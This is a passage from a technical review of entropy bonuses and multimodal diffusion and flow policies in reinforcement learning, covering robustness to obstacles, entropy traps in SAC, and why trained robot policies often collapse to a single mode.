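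- **Changed rewards.** On four control tasks, only the maximum-entropy policy did well under the worst-case reward, r − log π. This is weak evidence, because the average of that reward is the return plus the entropy, which is what maximum-entropy training already maximises.

A navigation task is more informative about safety. The agent had to get past penalized regions early in the run, and then a new L-shaped obstacle appeared. The maximum-entropy policy kept its entropy low near the penalized regions and raised it afterwards, and it often got around the obstacle. With constant noise added, the ordinary policy also got around the obstacle, but it entered the penalized regions.

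### Noise along one route

Ashlag and colleagues ran a similar manipulation test and got the opposite result for the ordinary entropy bonus. They found that policies trained with this bonus could fail catastrophically when a large obstacle blocked the best path, because the randomness was spread along a single dominant route. The size of the obstacle may explain the difference from the puck experiment, since a policy that varies slightly around one path can avoid a small obstacle more easily than a large one.

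The bonus adds up over time, which favours wobbling along one route over keeping several open. Suppose each of the robot's four routes takes ten steps. Choosing evenly among them at the start adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, once. Doubling the width of the steering noise on a single route adds log 2 at every step, or 6.9 nats in total. If the road is wide enough to tolerate the noise, the robot gets a larger bonus for wobbling than for keeping all four routes open.

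Ashlag and colleagues instead reward state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread over different states. Four separate routes of equal length cover four times as many places as one, so they add log 4 to this measure, while slight variation along a single route adds little. In the obstacle test, the agent trained with state entropy often went around the obstacle. In further tests, it did better against obstacles and no worse against small, uniform changes. The advantage shrank when the training algorithm estimated the visits from only a few runs.

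Their theory matches this division. Action entropy protects against an adversary who knows what the policy does in each state, and state entropy protects against one who knows where the agent spends its time. Adding action entropy to state entropy weakens their guarantee for changed dynamics. However, they do not claim the guarantee is tight, and action entropy often helped in their experiments.

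### Protection with a single mode

Entropy can also protect a policy by means other than alternative routes. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained Gaussian policies to control two simulated chaotic systems, with ten training runs at each of five entropy settings. The entropy bonus faded to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished training on the same objective. The researchers then added noise to the observations.

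Policies that started with a moderate bonus lost less performance than those with none. With larger bonuses, robustness kept improving on one system but got worse on the other. The more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights, which usually make the action change more gradually with the observation. Some obstacle layouts require nearly the opposite, an abrupt switch between left and right.

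Keeping several actions open can also help an agent stay within safety limits. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines an entropy bonus with penalties for failure, and finds that the resulting policies stay safe under stronger action noise than they were trained with. When the penalties are large, an agent at the edge of a cliff has few actions to randomise over, so it gets a larger entropy bonus by keeping its distance. The protection comes from having many safe actions available, whether or not they form separate modes. However, Zhang and colleagues show that the bonus can cause training to fail on tasks that require precise, low-entropy actions.

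### Switching routes after getting stuck

Li, Krohn and colleagues test separate modes more directly. Their algorithm, Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient, comes from *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) and learns several routes without demonstrations:

1. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states encourages the agent to explore.
2. The algorithm groups successful runs by the similarity of their paths, without knowing the number of groups in advance.
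3. Each group gets its own critic, so a short route cannot crowd out a longer one.
4. Each critic improves the actions in its own group, and the diffusion policy learns to imitate the improved actions from all the groups together.

The policy also receives a code for the group, which lets a user request a particular route.

Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient was tested on four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot and on four robot-arm tasks, all with a reward only for success. In the two mazes with the most routes, its policy used 4.3 and 3.8 modes on average, while no baseline used more than one. This variety did not improve success while the mazes stayed the same. TD3, a standard algorithm with a deterministic policy, also succeeded in every run in those two mazes. It took about 40% fewer steps, because the multimodal policy sometimes took a long route. Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient also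 took about five times as long to train.

The advantage appeared when Li, Krohn and colleagues added random obstacles after training. If the robot stayed in one place for ten steps, a simple planner switched it to another mode.

| Method | Success with new obstacles | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient with planner | 100% | 162 |
| DIPO (diffusion) | 50% | 294 |
| TD3 (deterministic) | 50% | 310 |
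| Soft actor-critic (Gaussian) | 45% | 342 |
| Diffusion-QL (diffusion) | 45% | 421 |
| Consistency-AC (few-step generative policy) | 10% | 582 |
| RPG (policy with a hidden mode variable) | 0% | 700 |

The averages cover 20 random seeds. The last two methods rarely solved the mazes even without new obstacles, so they are not useful comparisons. The others usually solved the original mazes but got stuck when an obstacle blocked their way. Their success rates were near 50%, presumably because the obstacles missed their single route about half the time.

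This is the case in the last row of the four-route table, where an agent with a list of routes tries another when one fails. The modes provide the list, but the planner switches between routes, and only one method had a planner. The experiment does not show that sampling routes at random would have worked as well, or that one multimodal policy is better than several single-route policies with the same planner. It also relies on failure being harmless, since the robot can stand against a wall for ten steps and then walk away.

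### Rewarding distance between actions

Wang and colleagues leave the choice of route to chance, with no planner. Their bonus replaces entropy with the average log-distance between two actions *x* and *y* that the policy samples independently in the same state:

D(s) = E[log ‖x − y‖].

The policy maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + αD(sₜ))], and training adjusts α to keep D near a target. The bonus D requires only samples, so it also works for generative policies. Wang and colleagues estimate it from eight pairs of actions. The logarithm in D prevents two tight clusters from scoring highly just because they are far apart, since pairs within the same cluster have very small distances, whose strongly negative logarithms pull the average down.

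The steering example shows how this bonus differs from entropy.

| Steering policy | Entropy (nats) | Average log-distance |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow curve at +1 | −0.88 | −2.59 |
| One curve at +1, twice as wide | −0.19 | −1.90 |
| Two narrow curves, at −1 and +1 | −0.19 | −0.95 |
| One wide curve at 0 | 1.42 | −0.28 |

Doubling the width of a curve adds 0.69 to both entropy and the log-distance. Adding a mode on the other side of the obstacle also adds 0.69 to entropy but adds 1.64 to the log-distance, so the new bonus favours separate modes more strongly than entropy does. However, like entropy, it does not measure the number of modes, and the wide curve that often hits the obstacle still scores highest, so the task reward has to rule that policy out.

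Wang and colleagues tested the bonus in three mazes where a ball starts from a fixed point and earns a reward of 100 for reaching any of several goals. They trained two versions, one with a diffusion policy and one with a network that turns noise into an action in a single step. They compared these with soft actor-critic and three algorithms designed for multimodal policies. After training, they either removed half the goals or blocked the shortest paths. They counted a test as successful if the agent reached a goal at least once in five independent attempts.

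The single-step version was the most robust in all three mazes. Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2017), which uses the same kind of network with an ordinary entropy bonus, generally came second. The diffusion version also used the new bonus but reached fewer goals than soft Q-learning, so the type of network seems to matter at least as much as the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that 20 denoising steps may have been too few.

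Scoring a policy by the best of five attempts strongly favours variety. Suppose a maze has four goals and two disappear at random. A policy that always heads for the same goal succeeds half the time, however often it tries. A policy that chooses among all four with equal probability also succeeds half the time on one attempt, but 97% of the time within five. The results are good evidence that variety helps an agent that can start again, but they provide little evidence about its first attempt.

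### Different actions, same route

For any of this to help, different actions must lead to different routes. A robot arm with spare joints can move its elbow in many ways while its hand follows one path, and an obstacle on that path stops all of them. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, therefore measure variety in the states that the robot reaches. As in DSRL, a second policy chooses the input noise of a frozen generative policy, here according to a label *z*. A classifier *q* tries to recover the label from the resulting state, and the robot earns a bonus of

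log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the label's probability before the run. With four equally likely labels, a state that identifies the label with certainty earns log 4, or 1.39. The robot can earn this at every step along a distinctive route, whereas the entropy bonus rewards the choice of route only once. A user can also select the label when the robot runs, which would allow the kind of orderly retry that worked in the mazes.

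However, the bonus allows the routes to overlap in places. If all four cross the same bridge, the classifier can still tell them apart on either side of it, but closing the bridge blocks them all.

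## When does rewarding variety teach the wrong behaviour?

An entropy bonus can help a policy get round new obstacles, but it can also make the policy worse at the task it trained on. Writers use "over-exploration" for at least three problems, each with its own remedy:

- **Unsafe trials.** During training, the agent tries dangerous actions in order to learn about them. Training in simulation or behind a safety filter limits the harm.
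- **A mistaken objective.** Training finds exactly the policy that the objective asks for, and that policy is bad at the task.
- **Leftover randomness.** The policy has learned the right action but still adds noise to it. Engineers can often switch the noise off. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, for example, judge trained policies with the width of the bell curve set to zero.

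A mistaken objective is the hardest of these to notice, because training appears to have worked.

### A precise success and an easy failure

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a two-step task in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best policy goes to the good state, aims for the middle of the rewarded range and receives 1.

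Under the maximum-entropy objective, the value of a state is

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da.

With α = 1 and no discount, this gives

V(good) = log(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61,

V(bad) = log(2 e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31.

In the bad state the agent loses 1, but it can choose evenly from the whole range of actions, which adds an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, for a total of −0.31. In the good state it gains 1, but it has to stay inside a band of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most log 0.2, or −1.61, so the total is at most −0.61. The objective therefore gives a higher score to the state that always fails. Zhang and colleagues report −0.304 for the bad state and −0.603 for the good one because they multiply both totals by a discount of 0.99, which does not change their order.

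The preference depends on α. Leaving out the negligible term for misses, the good state has the higher value when

1 + α log 0.2 > −1 + α log 2,

which simplifies to α < 2/log 10, or about 0.87. The best policy under the objective chooses the good state over the bad one with odds of 0.1 exp(2/α) to 1.

| α | V(good) | V(bad) | Chance of choosing the good state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
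| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 99.95% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% | 0.69 |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% | −0.15 |
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% | −0.57 |

At α = 1 the exact optimum still succeeds 42% of the time. Always choosing the most probable action would lower that rate, because the most probable first actions all lead to the bad state.

The threshold falls when success requires precision in several action components at once. With the same rewards, if each of *n* components had to stay within a tenth of its range, the threshold would be 2/(n log 10). That is 0.22 for a drone with four rotor speeds and 0.11 for a robot with eight joints.

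### How much does a more expressive policy help?

The values above assume a policy that can take any shape. A Gaussian policy does worse in the good state because it cannot spread evenly across the band and stop at the edges. It has to stay narrow because the penalty for a miss is 20. The best Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.036, which lowers the value of the good state from −0.61 to −1.02. The bad state then becomes preferable when α exceeds about 0.73. A more expressive policy would therefore choose the good state for α between 0.73 and 0.87, but above 0.87 the bad state has the higher value even for an unrestricted policy.

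Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Gaussian policy on this task, and almost all its runs ended in the bad state. They report values of −1.70 and −0.49 for the trained policy, but the centres and widths they give for its curves imply a smaller gap in the same direction, about −1.2 and −0.3. They also ran PPO without an entropy bonus, and it learned to choose the good state.

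### Building the trap into other tasks

The toy problem generalises. Zhang and colleagues prove that they can add a similar trap to any task with continuous actions, using what they call an entropic bifurcation extension. To change the preferred behaviour in a state *s*:

1. They insert a waypoint before each state that the agent could reach next from *s*.
2. At each waypoint, one interval of actions, of width w₁, continues to the original next state. Another, of width w₂, leads to a new dead end.
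3. They adjust the widths and the reward at the dead end to give the waypoint whatever value they want.

If Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ the value of the dead end, the waypoint is worth

V = α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)).

The construction makes a chosen distribution π optimal in *s* by setting the waypoints' values so that Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). A small extra reward for continuing cancels the discount for the additional step. An ordinary reward-maximising agent continues at every waypoint, so its best policy and its return stay the same. The construction can make the worst policy in the original task optimal under the entropy objective if it is applied to every state.

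The traps may have to be extreme. Suppose the left half of the actions leads to a state worth 10 and the right half to a state worth 0. For the policy to go right 99% of the time at α = 1, the right-hand waypoint must be worth 4.6 more than the left-hand one. One way is to keep the right-hand value at 0 and shrink the width of the band of actions that continues on the left to less than a two-millionth of a unit. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. The method also assigns values to next states, so it cannot distinguish two actions that lead to the same next state and earn the same reward.

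More data does not remove the trap. The calculations assume perfect knowledge of every reward and transition, so extra experience would only make the critic's estimates of −0.61 and −0.31 more accurate. Exploration can fix a policy that has never found the narrow band, but here the alternative scores higher under the objective even when the band has been found.

### A bonus for not finishing

An entropy bonus can also distort behaviour by rewarding the agent for prolonging a task. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of five positions, where the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. An agent that acts completely at random has an entropy of 0.69, so with α = 0.2 it receives a bonus of 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09 per step. The bonus stops when the task ends, so the agent does better by never finishing.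 With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress. When SAC tuned α automatically, it eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly than versions without the distortion.

Entropy can also be negative for continuous actions, which turns the bonus into a penalty for every extra step and gives the agent an incentive to finish too early.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated two-legged walker. After about a million training steps, the robot began doing the splits, which kept it from falling and let it collect the entropy bonus until the time limit. The bonus had mostly faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

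### SAC against PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks with five training runs each. PPO did better on three that require precise actions:

- **Vehicle.** A car moving at speed has to steer onto a curved track. At a critical moment, SAC kept driving forward and steered further off the track, while PPO braked and steered back.
- **Quadrotor.** A drone follows a straight path. SAC learned a simplified version in which it controlled only total thrust and pitch, but it failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds. PPO learned both.
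- **OpenCat.** A simulated four-legged robot has to walk by controlling eight joints.

SAC did better on the other three. In one, the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal, and the reward for getting closer draws it towards the wall. PPO stopped in front of the wall and its actions became less random, which made an escape less likely. SAC got around the ends of the wall because of its entropy bonus. Since PPO had no entropy bonus, the comparison does not show whether a small or temporary one would have been enough.

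SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy. For example, SAC reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from recent runs. Other researchers have traced some of SAC's failures to how the task was set up. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) attributes SAC's poor results in large-scale training of walking robots to "a handful of fixable bugs", including badly scaled limits on the actions. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (2025), Raffin also found that the action limits mattered, then tuned SAC to learn as fast as PPO with thousands of simulated robots.

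SAC can also control complicated robots. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a stabilised version that controls every joint of a humanoid. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports maximum-entropy policies that transferred from simulation to a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which it credits partly to training that varied the simulator's physics. SAC performing worse than PPO is therefore weak evidence of an entropy trap.

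Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same stored experience as SAC's own critic, but without the entropy bonus. In the critical vehicle state, the second critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that would steer the car back to the track, while SAC's own critic gave its highest values to actions that would take the car further away. The stored experience contained enough information to find the right action, so the entropy bonus probably caused the mistake.

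### Ignoring entropy where it misleads

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt, which chooses between the two critics separately in each state. It samples several actions, computes their values under both critics and measures how similar the two lists of values are. If they are similar, the policy learns from the critic with entropy, and otherwise from the critic without it. The researchers also added this switch to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm.

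| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, α tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The numbers are average returns ± standard deviation, and higher is better. The switch improved both algorithms on the two precise tasks, though the spreads for SAC and SAC-AdaEnt overlap heavily on the vehicle task. Automatic tuning, which adjusts one α for all states, raised returns on the vehicle task but lowered them on the quadrotor.

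The similarity measure is based on the angle between the two lists of values, so it can miss a disagreement when all the values are large. For instance, the lists (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) rank two actions in opposite order, but their similarity is 0.99995 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly becomes unrealistic when actions have many components.

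### Removing entropy from the critic

Yu and colleagues propose a simpler change, a variant called SACLite, which removes the entropy reward from the critic but still uses entropy to keep the policy's current action distribution wide. In standard SAC, that reward raises the critic's value estimates for future states where the policy can act randomly.

In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, leaving future entropy out of the critic is enough to restore the right preference. The critic then values the good state at almost exactly 1 and the bad state at −1. With α = 1, the policy chooses the good state 88% of the time, up from 42%. The remaining failures come from the policy's randomness, and executing the most probable action removes them.

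SACLite performed at least as well as SAC across Yu and colleagues' control tasks, and its policies were comparably robust. However, the theorems linking entropy to robustness cover the full objective, so they do not apply to SACLite.

Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues make the same separation in FMER, their algorithm for flow policies. The critic estimates ordinary return, while the policy must keep its entropy, averaged over states, above a target:

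E[H(π(·|s))] ≥ H̄.

Because the entropy target applies to the average across states, the policy can act precisely in some states if it acts more randomly in others. If the target is −1 and one state in ten needs an entropy of −3, the policy can still meet the target by averaging about −0.78 in the rest. During training, the target falls from 0 to minus the number of action components.

### Setting a budget for the whole run

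Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, object that automatic tuning of α requires the same randomness in every state. Strictly, the usual target applies to the average over states, although a single α does give randomness the same weight in every state. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, trains one critic for reward and another for future entropy, then adjusts α until the total entropy over a run matches a target.

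This does not remove the trap, because the policy still maximises reward plus α times present and future entropy. At α = 1, it would still favour the bad state in the toy problem. The budget helps only if it leads to a lower α. Zhan and colleagues also prove that a smaller budget can raise an upper bound on the return, but a higher bound does not guarantee a higher return.

In tests, DSAC-E scored 7,780 on a two-legged walking task, compared with 6,424 for the algorithm it extends, and 12,542 compared with 10,829 on a humanoid task. The entropy budget for these two tasks was set twenty times stricter than the default because random actions easily make the robots fall. This budget is −20 nats per joint per step, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A policy that meets this budget is almost deterministic, so some of the gain may come from removing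 randomness rather than distributing it better.

### Removing the bonus late

An entropy bonus may help early in training even if it distorts the final policy. Ahmed and colleagues showed this in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They calculated every update exactly, so noisy estimates could not affect the results, yet about a quarter of the runs ended with a policy that went to the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it, none did.

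Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues tested late removal on a simulated kitchen task, where a robot arm has 280 steps to complete up to seven jobs and receives a reward only when it finishes one.

| Entropy constraint in FMER | Share of jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Kept for all million steps | 40% |
| Removed after 500,000 steps | 40% |
| Never used | 0% |

The last row shows that FMER needs the entropy constraint. Without it, FMER's rule for weighting sampled actions became unstable and the policy collapsed. This result doesn't show that every generative policy needs such a constraint, since DPMD, a diffusion method without one, completed 21% of the jobs.

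Keeping the constraint too long may also lower the return. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, FMER's return peaked and then fell to 2,913, while SAC reached 3,319. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues attribute this to exploration that lasted longer than this simple task needed. They tested removing the constraint late in training on the kitchen task and a walking robot, but not on Hopper.

Removing the bonus later may not undo what the policy has already learned. The walker that did the splits kept doing them long after its bonus had faded. In the kitchen task, the critic never included the constraint, so FMER had no such behaviour to unlearn.

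### Variety without an entropy bonus

Replacing entropy with another measure of variety does not necessarily help. For example, Wang and colleagues' log-distance bonus rewards a policy when two actions sampled in the same state are far apart. Making the available range ten times wider raises the highest possible log-distance by log 10, the same increase as for entropy. If this bonus also counts in future states, the toy problem's threshold is still 0.87.

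A policy can instead get its modes from the task or from data. Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient uses separate critics, so its policy can keep a route that offers little randomness. EXPO and RAMAC draw their variety from recorded behaviour, so they are largely limited to the routes in that data.

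## Do trained policies keep their modes, and do the modes explain their success?

Diffusion and flow policies have become popular for robots that learn from demonstrations, and the usual explanation for their success is that they can represent several ways of doing a task. If some people pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a policy that averages the two grasps may achieve neither, while a generative policy can learn both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses this example but adds that whether a policy keeps distinct strategies also depends on training and on how it samples at run time.

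According to this explanation, trained policies have several modes and succeed because of them. Researchers can test these two claims separately.

### The same network with and without noise

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested both claims on 28 common imitation benchmarks. They compared flow policies with regression policies, which output a single action and learn by minimising squared error. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a better network, so Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both and set the noise and time inputs to zero for regression. The choice of network affected performance much more than the choice between flow and regression. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

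They then looked in the states where they most expected to find modes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. When the robot is on the block's axis of symmetry, going round the block to the left or to the right is equally good, but every trajectory they sampled from the trained policy went to the same side. Actions sampled at the start of a kitchen task, where the robot could do any of several jobs first, also formed a single cluster.

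Another test replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy were choosing between left and right, the average would often be a bad action.

| Task | Success with the average action | Success with random noise | Success with noise set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Push-T | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Kitchen | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Averaging lowered performance by only two to four percentage points. This test could miss a momentary choice, because the robot soon observes again and can still pick a side. However, the direct samples from Push-T support the same conclusion.

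Pan and colleagues also removed the variation in the demonstrations by recording new ones from a flow policy with its noise set to zero, so that each observation had exactly one correct action. A flow policy trained on them still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, and they conclude that multimodality cannot explain the whole gap. But the gap was more than twice as large with the original human demonstrations, at 78% to 58%. Variation in human behaviour may therefore matter more than they suggest, although that variation could be ordinary inconsistency rather than separate modes.

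Flow policies did not switch more sharply between actions either. On Push-T, the flow policy's action changed about half as fast with the observation as the regression policy's. Pan and colleagues prove a related limit for log-concave action distributions, a common type with a single peak. However many steps the flow takes, its final action can change with the observation at most √(1 + 1/κ) times as fast as its velocity does. If the distribution is a bell curve, 1/κ is its variance.

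### A two-step policy that matches flow

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a policy with only two steps and no randomness at run time. Its network π takes an observation *o*, a partly formed action and a time, and training minimises

E[ ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖² ],

where *a* is the recorded action and *z* is noise. The first term teaches the network to guess the action from the observation alone. The second teaches it to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. To act, the policy makes a first guess â = π(o, 0, 0) and then executes π(o, 0.9â, 0.9).

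This policy performed about as well as flow policies that used nine steps. On the hardest part of LIBERO, a suite of 130 robot tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with the same loss.

Noise during training and a second step worked only in combination. Noise alone did no better than regression, and a second step alone did worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that the first guess is always slightly wrong, and that noise prepares the second step to correct it. They do not know why flow and the two-step policy also stayed closer to plausible expert actions after small disturbances, even though all the methods predicted held-out demonstrations equally well.

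In the steering example, the recorded commands are exactly −1 and +1 in equal numbers. With two steps, the best first guess is 0, and by symmetry the second step also returns 0, so the vehicle hits the obstacle. But if a small error makes the first guess 0.02, the ideal second step returns tanh(81 × 0.02) = 0.92, and the vehicle passes clearly on the right. The second step can thus turn a small deviation from 0 into a definite choice, but it makes the same choice every time it sees the same observation.

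Committing to one good action is enough for most of these benchmarks. The policies Pan and colleagues examined had no alternative actions to fall back on, so the results do not show that alternatives are useless. Their study covers only imitation learning, and they leave open whether its conclusions hold for reward-based fine-tuning or large-scale pretraining.

### One recorded action per observation

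When a policy that can represent several modes learns only one, Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Two camera images or sets of joint positions are almost never identical, so each observation in the data comes with just one action. The data therefore fit an expert who chooses at random as well as they fit one whose choice depends on tiny differences in the situation.

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how many actions they recorded for each observation. They designed a task with four equally good modes and trained every diffusion policy on 1,000 examples. Some datasets had one action for each of 1,000 observations, while others had 100 actions for each of 10 observations.

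The policies largely memorised their data. When trained on one action per observation, they used a single mode at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no others. When trained on 100 actions per observation, they used all four modes evenly. The difference disappeared with datasets of 100,000 examples, which shows that diffusion policies can find the modes without repeated observations if the data are dense enough.

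A short inequality explains the link between memorising and losing modes. Let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Then, at any observation in the data,

|W₁(policy, expert) − W₁(data, expert)| ≤ W₁(policy, data).

If the policy reproduces its data, the right side is near zero, so the policy is about as far from the expert as the data are. In the steering example, the expert chooses −1 and +1 equally often. If the data contain only a single action of +1, their distance from the expert is 1, because half the probability has to move by 2. More training on the same data cannot reduce this distance.

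Chew Chia and colleagues then applied the idea to a simulated robot unloading a truck. At randomly chosen moments, they asked the demonstrator for several actions from the same state. In one test state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of them, while ten from a policy trained the standard way all gave the same grasp. On this task, the new policy also succeeded more often in single runs. The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, or a planner that can propose several actions without executing them.

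In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found little multimodality in the demonstrations for standard robot simulations, where regression remained competitive. Their finding supports the view that benchmarks are part of the explanation.

### Balanced data, one direction

Policies sometimes collapse even when the training data contains the alternatives. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the Push-T block 180° from its target, so turning it clockwise or counter-clockwise was equally good. In every training batch, they paired each demonstration with its mirror image, which gave both directions exactly equal weight. They trained ten diffusion policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times.

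Each of the ten policies strongly favoured one direction, taking it in 97.6% of runs on average. Eight never used the other direction, so the remaining 2.4% came from two policies. The preferred direction varied between seeds, which rules out a hidden advantage for one side.

The problem came from what the networks learned, not from diffusion itself. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the trained network with a formula computed directly from the demonstrations, the same sampling procedure produced both directions about equally often. Across 256 noise draws, the formula's actions matched 174 different recorded actions, while the trained networks' actions matched an average of 2.6.

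They trace the problem to the random pairing of actions with noise during training. The network starts from an average of the two directions and must learn to separate them as the noise decreases. If it learns this only weakly, a small accidental bias can send nearly every sample in the same direction.

Their remedy is to match actions with noise before each training update. They draw as many noise samples as there are actions in the batch, then choose the pairing σ that minimises the total distance

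Σᵢ ‖ãᵢ − z_σ(i)‖,

where ãᵢ is an action rescaled to have roughly the same spread as the noise. Nobody has to label the modes or say how many there are.

When a flow policy is trained on the steering example, random pairing is equally likely to assign a noise draw of 0.40 to a left-hand or right-hand action, so the best initial velocity is −0.40, towards the middle. In a large batch, matching pairs positive draws with right-hand actions, so the initial velocity at 0.40 becomes 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and the point moves right from the start.

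The next table shows how often policies used the less common of two modes and how well they performed the task. The Push-T score is the share of the target that the block covers, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Less common mode, random pairing | Less common mode, matched | Score, random pairing | Score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
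| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit to plate (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The standard error of the Push-T average implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between seeds, so some of the ten policies probably stayed very one-sided. The real-robot results come from one trained policy per method and task.

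A restored mode may also work badly. In a task with four ways to rotate an object, matching restored a rotation that the standard policy never used. The new policy tried it in 11% of runs and succeeded in 40% of those, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%.

Datres and colleagues prove that a generative policy cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes if it is smooth, meaning that its action changes only slowly with the noise. In the steering example, suppose the action can change at most L times as fast as the noise. The noise values that produce actions between −0.5 and 0.5, which cause collisions, then fill an interval at least 1/L wide. If the policy splits evenly between left and right, that interval contains at least about 0.4/L of all draws, or 4% when L is 10. The policy can avoid these collisions by changing more sharply or by giving up one side, so training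 methods that favour smoothness tend to remove modes.

### What reward fine-tuning does to the modes

Fine-tuning with reward can remove modes that imitation learning preserved. Longhini and colleagues trained diffusion policies on varied demonstrations, then fine-tuned them with several standard methods, including DPPO, DSRL and a residual method that adds a small learned correction to each action. They repeated the fine-tuning with Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), which gives the robot a bonus when the label it received at the start can be inferred from the states it visits.

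They counted how many modes succeeded at least 80% of the time. The table gives the range across methods, averaged over three training runs. For the last two tasks, the BMD figures are for DSRL only.

| Task | Possible modes | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | With BMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift | 2 | 0 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Avoid | 24 | 20 | 1 to 6.3 | 7.3 to 10 |
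| Four-legged walking | 4 | 0 | 1 to 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Kitchen | 24 | 0 | 0.7 to 1 | 2.3 |

The original policies did have variety, despite the zeros. Before fine-tuning, the Lift policy used both modes about equally often but succeeded only 14% of the time, so most fine-tuning methods replaced two unreliable modes with one reliable one. The loss is clearer in Avoid, where the original policy already succeeded 94% of the time and fine-tuning raised this to 98–100% while eliminating most of its routes. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the reward favoured shorter routes. In Reach, every fine-tuning method kept both modes.

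BMD trains the robot in two stages. In the first, the robot receives only the bonus, which teaches it to produce a distinct behaviour for each label. The second stage introduces the task reward, which could destroy the modes if added before the robot had learned to match them to labels.

The average bonus also measures multimodality. For policies trained on one, two and four goals, it was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats. Perfectly distinguishable goals would give log 1, log 2 and log 4, or 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the estimate is low for two and four goals but still rises with the number of modes.

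The number of modes a policy keeps also depends on the fine-tuning method. On the walking task, the residual method kept 3.7 of the four modes without BMD, probably because small corrections cannot turn one direction into another. DSRL kept only one. Adding an ordinary entropy bonus or a novelty bonus did not help, but adding BMD raised the number to 3.7. On Lift, however, BMD did not help DPPO, which still solved the task in only one way.

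### Both directions at the switching point

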